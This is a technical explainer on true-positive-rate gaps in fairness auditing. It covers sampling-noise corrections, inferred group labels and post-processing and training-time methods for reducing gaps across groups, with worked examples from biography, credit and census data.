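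Low leakage and a small TPR gap are different goals. Most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, so any representation that separates nurses from surgeons reveals something about gender. Erasing gender completely must therefore reduce accuracy. A perfect occupation classifier would leak gender and still have a TPR gap of zero. Hiding gender among people who share an occupation is enough to equalize TPRs.

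### Language models as the classifier

Researchers have also begun to ask language models for the occupation directly, often "zero-shot", meaning without examples or further training. The resulting scores are hard to compare with the older ones and with each other.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens when a model is trained on its own output. For each biography, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose between the correct occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. They trained it first on human-written biographies, then repeatedly on biographies it had generated. In the "seeded" version, it continued the openings of real biographies. In the "few-shot" version, it generated new ones from three real examples.

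| Stage | Accuracy | TPR gap score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| After human-written biographies | 80.1% | 13.2 |
| Seeded, round 4 | 81.9% | 20.4 |
| Few-shot, round 2 | 78.9% | 18.8 |
| Few-shot, round 5 | 71.7% | 13.5 |

In the seeded version, the gap grew by more than half after the human-written stage while accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the change. The few-shot version is less clear because its gap rose and then fell almost back to 13.2, but by then accuracy had dropped by more than 8 points. Since random guessing produces no gap, the gap probably shrank because the classifier got worse, not because it became fairer.

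The original model's score of 10.3 also doesn't show that it is fairer than BERT, since choosing between two occupations is a different task from choosing among 28. The formula is uncertain too, because Proskurina and colleagues define the score as an average of squared gaps in their main text but as an RMS in their appendix. The RMS seems more likely, because an average squared gap of 0.103 would mean an RMS gap of 32 points.

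Two papers from October 2026 use measures that don't compare true positive rates. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 30,000 biographies to 16 open language models with between 0.36 and 9 billion parameters. They tested each model for demographic parity by comparing the distribution of predicted occupations for women with that for men. Their results imply that the average model was 17.8 percentage points less accurate than the best one, and that its gap between women and men was 10.4 points larger than that of the model with the smallest gap.

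*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a language model assigns a particular occupation to women and men at different rates among people who truly work in one sector. Restricting the comparison to one sector narrows it but doesn't make it a TPR gap. If men in the sector are more likely than women to be surgeons, a model that makes no mistakes will still show a gap in this audit, just as a lender that predicts every repayment correctly can fail demographic parity.

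*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate model to detect biased steps in a language model's written reasoning, using labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports smaller equalized odds and equality of opportunity gaps on the biographies, with no loss of accuracy. The detector learned from a different dataset, made up of questions about social bias, so the improvement carried over to a new task, but GPT-4o-mini's biases may have carried over too.

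### What the biographies record

Every score in this section depends on how the dataset was built. Its gender labels are binary and come from pronouns, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who don't fit either category. They call the labels "likely" self-identified because most people write their own online biographies in the third person, but they can't confirm who wrote any particular one.

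The occupation labels come from the same source, and each person has only one, the title in the opening sentence, even if they have several jobs. A surgeon who teaches at a medical school may begin with "is a professor", and a classifier that predicts "surgeon" is then counted as wrong. If women and men in the same position tend to lead with different titles, some of the TPR gap reflects that difference. The labels also don't measure how good anyone is at their job, so a TPR of 54.5% for female surgeons means only that the classifier predicted the stated title for 54.5% of them.

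People with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is unlikely to undermine their findings, and the tweet experiment gives some reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. There is less reason to expect the same numbers, because the fall from 14.6% to 11.6% depends on how many female surgeons are in the data.

Papers also use different versions of the collection. Ravfogel and colleagues had 393,423 biographies because some had disappeared from the web. The release in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* has 396,189, and Proskurina and colleagues trained on a balanced subset of 27,752.

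Testing language models raises a problem that didn't arise in the original study. Developers commonly train these models on the Common Crawl, so the training data may already include a test biography together with the opening sentence that names the occupation. A model's TPR would then partly measure memorization. If biographies of prominent men are repeated online more often than those of prominent women, memorization alone could produce a gender gap.

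## How far does sampling noise distort the score?

A test set is only a sample of the people a classifier might be used on, so the TPRs measured on it differ somewhat from the true ones. This noise is as likely to raise a signed gap as to lower it, but it tends to raise the RMS TPR gap.

The standard error gives the typical size of the noise. For one class and two groups with TPRs p₀ and p₁, it is

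standard error = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

Here n₀ and n₁ count only the people in each group who truly belong to the class. An auditor with 10,000 test biographies can still learn little about the gap in true positive rates for surgeons if only 30 of the biographies describe female surgeons.

Suppose a class has 30 women and 300 men in the test set, and both true TPRs are 0.75. The women add 0.1875/30 = 0.00625 to the variance of the gap and the men add 0.1875/300 = 0.000625, so the standard error is √0.006875, or 0.083. About 95% of test sets like this would give a gap between −0.16 and 0.16, even though the true gap is zero. With unlimited men the standard error would still be 0.079, whereas doubling the number of women would lower it to 0.061.

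### Why the RMS comes out too high

Squaring the gaps removes their signs, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. For each class,

expected squared gap = (true gap)² + (standard error)²

Averaging over the classes gives

expected RMS² = (true RMS)² + average squared standard error

If each of the 28 occupations had 30 women and 300 men, with a true TPR of 0.75 for both groups, the true RMS gap would be 0, but the measured RMS would be about 0.08. Adding more such classes would make the score vary less, but it would settle around 0.08 instead of 0. Sampling noise also inflates other summaries of the gaps. The mean absolute gap would be about 0.07 and the largest gap typically about 0.19.

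The distortion shrinks as the real disparity grows. With the same noise, a true RMS of 0.10 would produce a score of about 0.13, and a true RMS of 0.20 would produce a score of about 0.22.

Noise can also make a method for reducing bias look less effective than it is. If the method completely removed a true RMS of 0.10, the score would fall only from 0.13 to 0.083, an apparent reduction of 36%. When two classifiers have similar TPRs on the same test set, their noise terms are nearly equal, so subtracting one squared score from the other removes most of the inflation.

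### Rare classes and many classes

The plain RMS gives every class the same weight, so the rarest classes can contribute most of the noise. Suppose three classes each have 300 women and 300 men, a fourth has 6 women and 60 men, and every underlying TPR is 0.75. Sampling noise alone would produce an RMS of roughly 0.10, and the fourth class would account for 90% of the expected sum of squares. Without that class, the RMS would be about 0.035.

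If the test set stays the same size, more classes also mean fewer people in each. If 5,000 people are split evenly among the classes and two groups, and every TPR is 0.75, noise alone gives an RMS of about 0.017 for two classes and 0.065 for 28. A classifier with no disparity on either dataset can therefore look less fair on the one with more classes.

For the online biographies, the noise is probably modest. Even the smallest occupation, rappers, has about 350 biographies in a 25% test set. If a tenth of them were women, the class would resemble the example with 30 women and 300 men. Most occupations are much larger. Even if all 28 occupations were as noisy as the example, the RMS of 0.184 that Ravfogel and colleagues measured with BERT would correspond to a true RMS of about 0.16. Noise can't produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce differences of a few thousandths between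 methods.

### The same problem across groups

Lum and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of groups. They compared one rate, such as the TPR for a single class, across groups and showed that

expected variance across groups = true variance + average squared standard error

With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the formula for one class is a special case of theirs. They did not study averages over classes, but that extension needs only the fact that the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

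They examined the range, the largest and mean deviations, the variance, the ratio of the largest rate to the smallest, and the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with true rates spaced evenly from a chosen lower limit to 0.9, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations for each setting.

All six measures were too high on average, even when every group had the same true rate. The error grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller. So an auditor who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could conclude that a model varies more by language than by age when the true variation is the same.

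Since the excess in the variance has a known formula, Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of Y(1 − Y)/n

Here Y is a group's measured rate and n is the number of people it is based on. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for combining results from different experiments. The corrected value can be negative, in which case Lum and colleagues report 0.

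The correction was tested on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the true rates were either all 0.8 or spread from 0.1 to 0.9. In all four combinations, the corrected estimates centred on the true variance, while the uncorrected ones were too high.

The same subtraction works for the squared RMS over classes. If the measured RMS is 0.13 and the average squared standard error is 0.0069, the corrected RMS is √(0.0169 − 0.0069), or 0.10. The correction is less dependable for tiny groups. If a classifier correctly classifies all three women in a class, the estimated standard error of their TPR is 0, although three people are far too few to establish a TPR of 1.

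### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

Researchers often use the bootstrap to show how uncertain a score is. They draw a new sample from the test set, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a 95% interval. A good interval should contain the true value in about 95% of studies.

Lum and colleagues checked how often this happened for the variance across groups, using the same four combinations and 1,000 simulated datasets for each:

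| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups had equal true rates, the ordinary intervals never contained the true variance of 0. The original test set already contains one round of sampling noise, and resampling it adds a second. The single correction removes only one of them. The double-corrected estimator removes both by replacing the term for each group with

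2Y\*(1 − Y\*)/n − Y\*(1 − Y\*)/n²

where Y\* is the group's rate in the resampled data.

The RMS over classes has the same weakness. In the example with 28 occupations and no disparity, the bootstrap scores would centre on about 0.12, further from 0 than the original score of 0.08. An uncorrected interval would almost never include 0, because the RMS is 0 only when the two groups' measured TPRs match exactly in every class. An interval that excludes 0 is therefore not evidence of a disparity.

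*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Fairlearn supports bootstrap intervals for equalized odds and related measures. Fairlearn's default gap can't be negative.

A double correction for the RMS would subtract this term for both groups in each class and average over the classes. Lum and colleagues' coverage figures apply only to variance across groups, so anyone using the RMS correction should first test it on simulated data with class sizes similar to their own.

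### A disparity that may not be there

Lum and colleagues also tried their method on the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database. They trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It was 87.3% accurate on the 30% of the data they used for testing. They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and all 40 combinations.

Some of these groups are very small. White people make up 86% of the test data, while the group the dataset labels American Indian and Eskimo makes up 0.9%. The oldest age group makes up 0.1%, or about 15 people. Each group's TPR depends only on its members who earned more than $50,000.

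The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in TPR by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included 0, so the data could no longer rule out equal TPRs. The TPRs may still have differed, because a real disparity affecting a few people could also produce an interval that includes 0.

### How small is too small?

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to fixed thresholds, such as flagging every gap above 0.2, because these treat a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They instead test whether a gap could plausibly be noise, given the groups' sizes. When every relevant count is at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

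Their main results concern demographic parity, but an auditor can apply the method to TPRs by keeping only the true members of a class. If a classifier misses 30% of true members overall, it must miss at least six in a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. If it misses 90% overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 true members, even if the classifier misses them all.

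Ferrara and colleagues' test still requires the user to choose a significance level, although they say it removes the arbitrary threshold. A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter. With a million true members in each group and TPRs near 0.75, a gap of 0.002 would be significant. Testing many classes separately also produces false alarms. With 28 independent tests at the 5% level and no disparity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%.

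### When group membership is a guess

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows each person's group, but often nobody has recorded it. US lenders, for example, are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Auditors may estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to give a probability for each racial group. A US regulator used BISG in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

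Random mistakes in group labels usually make a gap look smaller, as with the race labels that Romanov and colleagues inferred from names. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 60 of 100 creditworthy women, and the auditor guesses the wrong gender for 10% of each group. The people labelled men are then 90% men and 10% women, so their TPR is 0.78. The TPR for those labelled women is 0.62, and the measured gap falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

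Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) derive the general formula in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*. If g₁ and g₂ are the shares of each group's true members assigned to the wrong group, and the two groups have equally many true members, then

measured gap = true gap × |1 − g₁ − g₂| / [1 − (g₁ − g₂)²]

For a fixed number of mistakes, the measured gap is closest to the true gap when all the mistakes fall on one group. If the auditor mislabels 20 men and no women, the measured gap is 0.167 instead of 0.16.

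Unequal group sizes make the shrinkage worse. If the auditor mislabels 10% of each group in a sample of 30 women and 300 men, the auditor would label 27 women and 30 men as women. The measured gap would be less than half the true one.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions about true members of the class. Without this assumption, the measured gap can also be too large. Awasthi and colleagues used several models to guess gender in the Adult dataset, where the true TPR gap was 0.115. Here are four of them:

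| Model used to guess gender | Accuracy | Measured TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 0.124 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 0.205 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 0.103 |
| Logistic regression with three features | 82.7% | 0.120 |

The model that was least accurate at guessing gender gave the estimate closest to the true gap, so this accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model measures a disparity.

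Asking some people for their true group can improve the estimate of the gap. Awasthi and colleagues guessed footballers' nationalities from their names, then used 100 players with known nationality to correct the estimated gap. This reduced the average error from 0.083 to 0.054. Using only those 100 players gave an average error of 0.084. On the Adult data, where mistakes in guessing gender were related to the predictions, the same correction made the estimate worse. Asking for the true gender of the people whose gender the model was least sure about worked better there.

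### Weighting people by probability

An auditor can also weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to one. A person with a 70% probability of being Black then counts as 0.7 of a person in the Black group's rate. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proposed such an estimator for demographic parity. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the estimate is necessarily biased if decisions depend on race even among people whose other features are the same. An auditor may be trying to detect that very dependence.

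*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) replaces the weighted average with a regression of approvals on the race probabilities. This works if surname and address don't help predict approval once race is known. The paper also uses surnames alone, because addresses often violate that condition. On Los Angeles mortgage data, a version of the method that also adjusted for income reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The test was partly simulated and measured approval rates, so the improvement may not carry over to TPRs.

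In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) study weighted false negative rates, so their results apply directly to TPRs. The bias depends on the average error in the group probabilities among the true members the classifier misses and among those it recognises. An auditor can't observe these errors but can try a range of plausible values and report the resulting range of rates.

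In their simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling noise usually mattered more than this bias. They expect the same for small racial groups, although BISG is also much less accurate for some of these groups. It scores 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US groups but 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Bounds on the true gap

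A larger sample reduces sampling noise, but it can't replace missing information about groups. Suppose half the creditworthy applicants in a neighbourhood are Black, half are white, and the lender approves half of them. It might have approved only the Black applicants, only the white applicants, or any mixture. Kallus and colleagues prove that an auditor with one dataset of decisions and another of race generally can't determine the TPR gap, even with unlimited data. The exceptions are when the information shared by both datasets, such as surname and address, perfectly predicts race or the outcomes, or when the auditor makes strong assumptions.

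They therefore calculated the narrowest range of gaps that fits both datasets. In data on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they examined how often an algorithm identified the patients who needed a high dose. Genetic information predicted both race and dose well enough to show that the algorithm had a lower TPR for Asian patients than for white patients, but the range for Black and white patients included gaps in both directions. For mortgage approvals, using county and income to predict race gave wide ranges that all included 0.

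A tighter bound is possible when the auditor knows how often the guesses are wrong. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) give a formula for the largest possible TPR gap in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, it reduces to

largest possible gap = absolute measured gap + u × (1/r₀ + 1/r₁)

Here u is the share of all people wrongly placed in each group, and r₀ and r₁ are the shares of all people who are true members of the class and labelled as belonging to each group. If u is 0.01 and both r₀ and r₁ are 0.25, the true gap could be as large as 0.13 when the measured gap is 0.05. That would happen only if every mistake involved a true member of the class and made the gap look smaller.

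Bharti and colleagues applied the general formula to chest X-rays, using a model that guessed patients' sex with a 2.3% error rate. They could guarantee that the diagnostic classifier's TPR gap was no more than about 0.10. The guarantee depends on a condition that an auditor can check without knowing anyone's true sex, but it also assumes the error rates come from the same population.

### What to publish with the score

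Han and colleagues' checklist already covers the formula and the number of people in each class and group, which readers need for the test set in particular. To let readers judge the noise as well, researchers should also publish:

- **The score expected with no disparity.** Researchers can calculate it from the standard errors. They can also shuffle the group labels among the true members of each class and recalculate the RMS many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores reach the real one, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This is a single test, so it avoids the false alarms that come from testing 28 classes separately.
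- **The corrected score and a suitable interval.** Readers also need to know whether the interval reflects only the choice of test set or also the variation from retraining the classifier.
- **The source of the group labels.** If the labels are guesses, the report needs their error rates, preferably for true members of each class, and the range of gaps they allow.

For the example with 28 occupations and a true RMS of 0.10, one could report the main result as "RMS TPR gap 0.13; 0.08 expected from noise alone; 0.10 after correction".

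## How can the gap be reduced, and at what cost?

A developer can narrow a gap in true positive rates by changing the training data, the training objective, or the outputs of a finished model. The last approach, post-processing, is the simplest, and Hardt and colleagues proposed a version of it together with the equality of opportunity criterion.

### One threshold per group

Suppose the lender from the loan example approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Lowering the minimum score raises both the TPR and the FPR:

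| Minimum score | TPR, group A | FPR, group A | TPR, group B | FPR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 640 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 560 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 520 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Plotting each group's TPR (vertical) against its FPR (horizontal) gives one receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve per group. Equality of opportunity requires the groups to have the same TPR, so the lender can draw a horizontal line at any TPR and use the score where it crosses each group's curve as that group's threshold. A line at 0.8 crosses group A's curve at a score of 600 and group B's at 520.

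Lines at other heights also give parity, but with different results:

| Thresholds for A and B | TPRs | Would-be repayers approved | Would-be defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 (now) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 110 | 50 |
| 680 and 600 | 0.6 in both | 90 | 36 |
| 640 and 560 | 0.7 in both | 105 | 57 |
| 600 and 520 | 0.8 in both | 120 | 80 |

Hardt and colleagues choose the shared TPR that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns, the three fair options, with TPRs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, earn 54, 48 and 40 units, so the lender would choose 0.6. If a default costs half as much, the same options earn 72, 76.5 and 80 units, and the lender would choose 0.8.

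If the score is the best possible prediction from the available features and the group, no other classifier using that information can meet the criterion with a lower loss. For an imperfect score, Hardt and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference, across all thresholds and groups, between its TPR or FPR and that of the best score. This bound is loose, since a difference of 0.05 allows an extra loss of 0.14. Putzel and Lee cite later work by Woodworth and colleagues, who showed that post-processing can do much worse than other methods when the original predictor is far from optimal.

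A developer who has only the yes-or-no decisions, not the scores, must change some decisions at random. To raise group B's TPR from 0.6 to 0.8, the lender would approve a random half of the group B applicants it now refuses. That adds 10 people who would repay and 60 who would not, so 90 defaulters in group B would get loans, compared with 60 at a threshold of 520.

### Why equalized odds needs random decisions

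Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR, so they must be at the same point on the graph. A pair of thresholds can achieve this only where the two curves meet. In the example, group A's curve is above group B's except at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

The lender can still reach points below a curve by adding randomness. Suppose it keeps the threshold of 600 for group B, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2. For group A, it selects everyone with a score of at least 560, which gives a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and then rejects a third of them at random. Group A's rates fall to 0.6 and 0.2, matching group B's, so equalized odds holds.

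Compared with a threshold of 600 for both groups, the lender now refuses 20 more people in group A who would have repaid, without avoiding any defaults or benefiting anyone in group B. In general, the best ROC curve available under equalized odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each point, so, as Hardt and colleagues note, the classifier must treat everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

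Equality of opportunity avoids this because a continuous curve passes through every height, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. (If many applicants share the same score, the lender may still need to break some ties at random.)

### What parity cost in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. The scores came from the credit bureau TransUnion and ranged from 300 to 850. The study calls them FICO scores, after the best-known brand. It compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people, and counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

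Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people at that score did not default. The study therefore assumed that a loan breaks even at an 82% chance of no default, which makes approving a defaulter 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing a non-defaulter. The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold for each race at the score where 82% of that group do not default. The other policies kept these shares of its profit:

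| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone ("race-blind") | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. The race-blind threshold cost almost nothing, but it left Black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters were the most likely to qualify.

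These percentages come from a calculation about a hypothetical lender and depend on the break-even rate. Default here means default on any of a person's accounts. Hardt and colleagues note that the risk of default on a new loan was much lower, at about 2% for a score of 620.

Hardt and colleagues argue for the criterion partly because the lost profit gives the lender a reason to predict better. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, whose creditworthy members then go without loans. Under parity, the lender bears the cost of assessing that group poorly. For example, with thresholds of 600 and 520, better data that cut group B's FPR from 0.4 to 0.2 would save the lender 30 bad loans.

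Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive because inaccuracy in one group restricts lending to every group. If group A had 10,000 creditworthy members instead of 100, the lender would lose 2,000 good customers to the random refusals, however small group B was.

The argument depends on the lender responding by approving more people in group B. The lender could instead achieve parity by raising group A's threshold to 680. Much of the burden would then fall on creditworthy applicants in group A, who can't improve the lender's predictions.

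### The legal problem with separate thresholds

With thresholds of 600 and 520, an applicant with a score of 560 gets a loan in group B but not in group A. If the groups are races or sexes, this is hard to reconcile with US law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders that aren't allowed to record race couldn't apply separate thresholds by race.

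The most profitable policy in the credit-score study also uses separate thresholds by race, so the legal objection to such thresholds doesn't apply only to fairness policies. The race-blind policy avoids this objection but leaves the gap in place. This is one reason to prefer methods that use group labels only during training, although the resulting model can still use features that are correlated with the group.

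### Post-processing with many classes

Putzel and Lee extend post-processing to any number of classes. Their method needs only the predicted labels, the true labels and the groups. For each group, it finds the probability with which to replace each predicted label with each possible final label. For instance, it might change 10% of women's "nurse" predictions to "surgeon".

If Z is a group's original confusion matrix and P contains these probabilities, the new confusion matrix is W = PZ. Each entry of W is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, so the developer can find P by solving a linear program, which is a standard and fast kind of optimisation. The program minimises expected error while requiring the diagonal of W (for equality of opportunity) or all of W (for equalized odds) to be the same across groups.

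The developer must then draw each person's final label at random from these probabilities, so two people in the same group with the same original prediction may receive different labels. Always choosing the most likely label would break the guarantee and could reproduce the original predictions.

The choice of loss also affects how often a classifier stops using a label, which closes that class's gap without helping anyone. In experiments on synthetic three-class data, 30% of the classifiers trained to minimise the ordinary error rate had stopped using at least one label. Giving every combination of class and group equal weight reduced this to 0.2%.

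The bigger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Their number is the square of the number of classes times the number of groups, which is 18 for three classes and two groups but 1,568 for the 28 occupations and two genders. Putzel and Lee tested the method on four real datasets, requiring whole confusion matrices to match. When they fitted and tested it on the same people, the disparity fell to exactly 0 every time. On new people, the results were very different:

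| Dataset | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 93% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 74% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 78% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The method worked only on the largest dataset, which also had the largest initial disparity. On the other three, it lowered accuracy and widened the disparity. Matching only the diagonals imposes fewer constraints and might have worked better, but the table doesn't include results for that approach.

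### Changing the training

Shen and colleagues compared several training-time methods on the tweets that Ravfogel and colleagues had used. Of the 100,000 training tweets, 40% were happy and in African American English, 40% were sad and in Standard American English, and each of the other two combinations made up 10%, so a classifier could again use dialect to predict sentiment. The test set contained all four combinations in equal numbers.

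**Balanced reweighting** weights each training example in inverse proportion to how common its combination of class and group is. A sad tweet in African American English then counts four times as much as a happy one, and dialect no longer predicts sentiment in the weighted data. Downsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples from the larger combinations, which would leave 40,000 tweets.

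**Adversarial training** adds a second network, trained to predict the group from the main model's internal representation of the text. The main model learns to predict sentiment while making the second network fail. INLP is instead applied to a representation that the model has already learned.

**Loss terms** penalise differences between groups directly. The usual loss for an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Shen and colleagues add a penalty:

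total loss = average loss + λ × sum of abs(loss for class y and group a − loss for class y)

The sum runs over every class and group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, the penalty adds λ to the weight of the worse-served group in each class and subtracts λ from the weight of the better-served group.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1% | 40.2 |
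| INLP | 72.8% | 36.8 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5% | 30.6 |
| Downsampling | 76.2% | 15.0 |
| Balanced reweighting | 76.2% | 14.7 |
| Loss term | 75.0% | 10.8 |

All five methods narrowed the gap and raised accuracy at the same time, because the dialect shortcut doesn't work on a balanced test set.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the uneven mix of dialects caused most of the gap, since balancing the data removed so much of it. The experiment is a favourable test for reweighting because the researchers created the imbalance themselves.

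The loss term gave the smallest gap, but it doesn't optimise the TPR gap exactly. It compares the probabilities the model gives the correct class, whereas the TPR depends only on which class has the highest probability. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 for everyone in one group. In the other group, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for half the people and 0.4 for the rest. Both groups have an average loss of 0.51, so the penalty is 0, but their TPRs are 1 and 0.5.

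### Two methods from 2026

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend to many classes a training method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018 for two. The algorithm repeats a simple cycle:

1. Train a classifier on weighted examples.
2. Measure how far it violates each fairness constraint, and increase the penalty for the constraints it violates most.
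3. Use the new penalties to reweight the examples and change some of their training labels, then train again.

The final product is a collection of classifiers, one of which is chosen at random for each prediction. The developer can require demographic parity, equalized odds or both. Equality of opportunity isn't a separate option, but equalized odds implies it, and the paper reports the largest TPR gap in any class. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, with the equalized odds constraint:

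| Dataset | Largest TPR gap before | Largest TPR gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice | 0.217 | 0.154 | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Crime rates of communities | 0.519 | 0.393 | 47.4% | 44.7% |
| Drug use | 0.359 | 0.324 | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Law school admission | 0.105 | 0.078 | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| Obesity level | 0.573 | 0.368 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Parkinson's severity | 0.352 | 0.156 | 47.3% | 47.9% |
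| Wine quality | 0.155 | 0.058 | 45.4% | 46.4% |

The gap fell on every dataset, and accuracy fell noticeably on only two, the ones with the most classes. The law school result is the most convincing because the dataset has 20,427 records and accuracy rose.

Some of the other results are weaker. In the wine data, the "groups" are types of wine, and 45.3% of the wines belong to the most common class. The classifier was hardly better than one that always predicts that class, so its small gap after correction means little. For obesity, each test set had only about 149 people in five classes, so sampling noise alone could produce a largest gap of 0.2 or more.

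Boubekraoui and colleagues also tested Putzel and Lee's post-processing on these datasets. On the contraceptive data, it gave an accuracy of 38.4% and a largest TPR gap of 0.687, both much worse than with no correction. The dataset has only 1,473 records, so the poor result fits Putzel and Lee's finding that their method needs a lot of data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, start from a mathematical description of the most accurate classifier that keeps disparities below a chosen limit. This classifier adjusts the estimated probability of each class and picks the class with the highest result. For equality of opportunity, it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the class and the group, which works much like setting a separate threshold for each group when there are two classes. Suppose the factor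 for surgeons is 1.2 for women and all other factors are 1. If a woman's estimated probabilities are 0.40 for surgeon and 0.45 for physician, her adjusted value for surgeon is 0.48, so the classifier labels her a surgeon. It would label a man with the same probabilities a physician.

The OptFair method has a training-time version and a post-processing version, and neither requires a person's group at prediction time. The post-processing version estimates the probability of each group from the person's other features and uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the factors. This helps when nobody has recorded the group, but the model still treats people differently according to their probable race or sex, so the legal objection may remain.

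Zhang and colleagues tested OptFair on census, exam and image data, including 1.66 million US census records with five income bands and five racial groups. They plotted results for equality of opportunity but give figures only for other criteria. To see how the method copes with more classes and groups, they applied equalized odds to CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, with a permitted disparity of 0.05:

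| Groups and classes | No correction: accuracy, disparity | Training version | Post-processing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 75.8%, 0.146 | 75.2%, 0.059 | 75.2%, 0.056 |
| 4 and 8 | 63.5%, 0.437 | 58.5%, 0.091 | 60.9%, 0.083 |
| 8 and 16 | 56.3%, 0.714 | 48.9%, 0.348 | 46.4%, 0.260 |

The correction reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point with two groups and four classes. With eight groups and 16 classes, it reduced accuracy by 7 to 10 points and still left a disparity at least five times the limit.

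OptFair also suggests that random decisions may often be unnecessary. In a separate test with demographic parity on four datasets, Zhang and colleagues replaced the random choice with a fixed one. Accuracy changed by less than a point, and the disparity rose by at most 0.011.

### Comparing methods when accuracy and parity conflict

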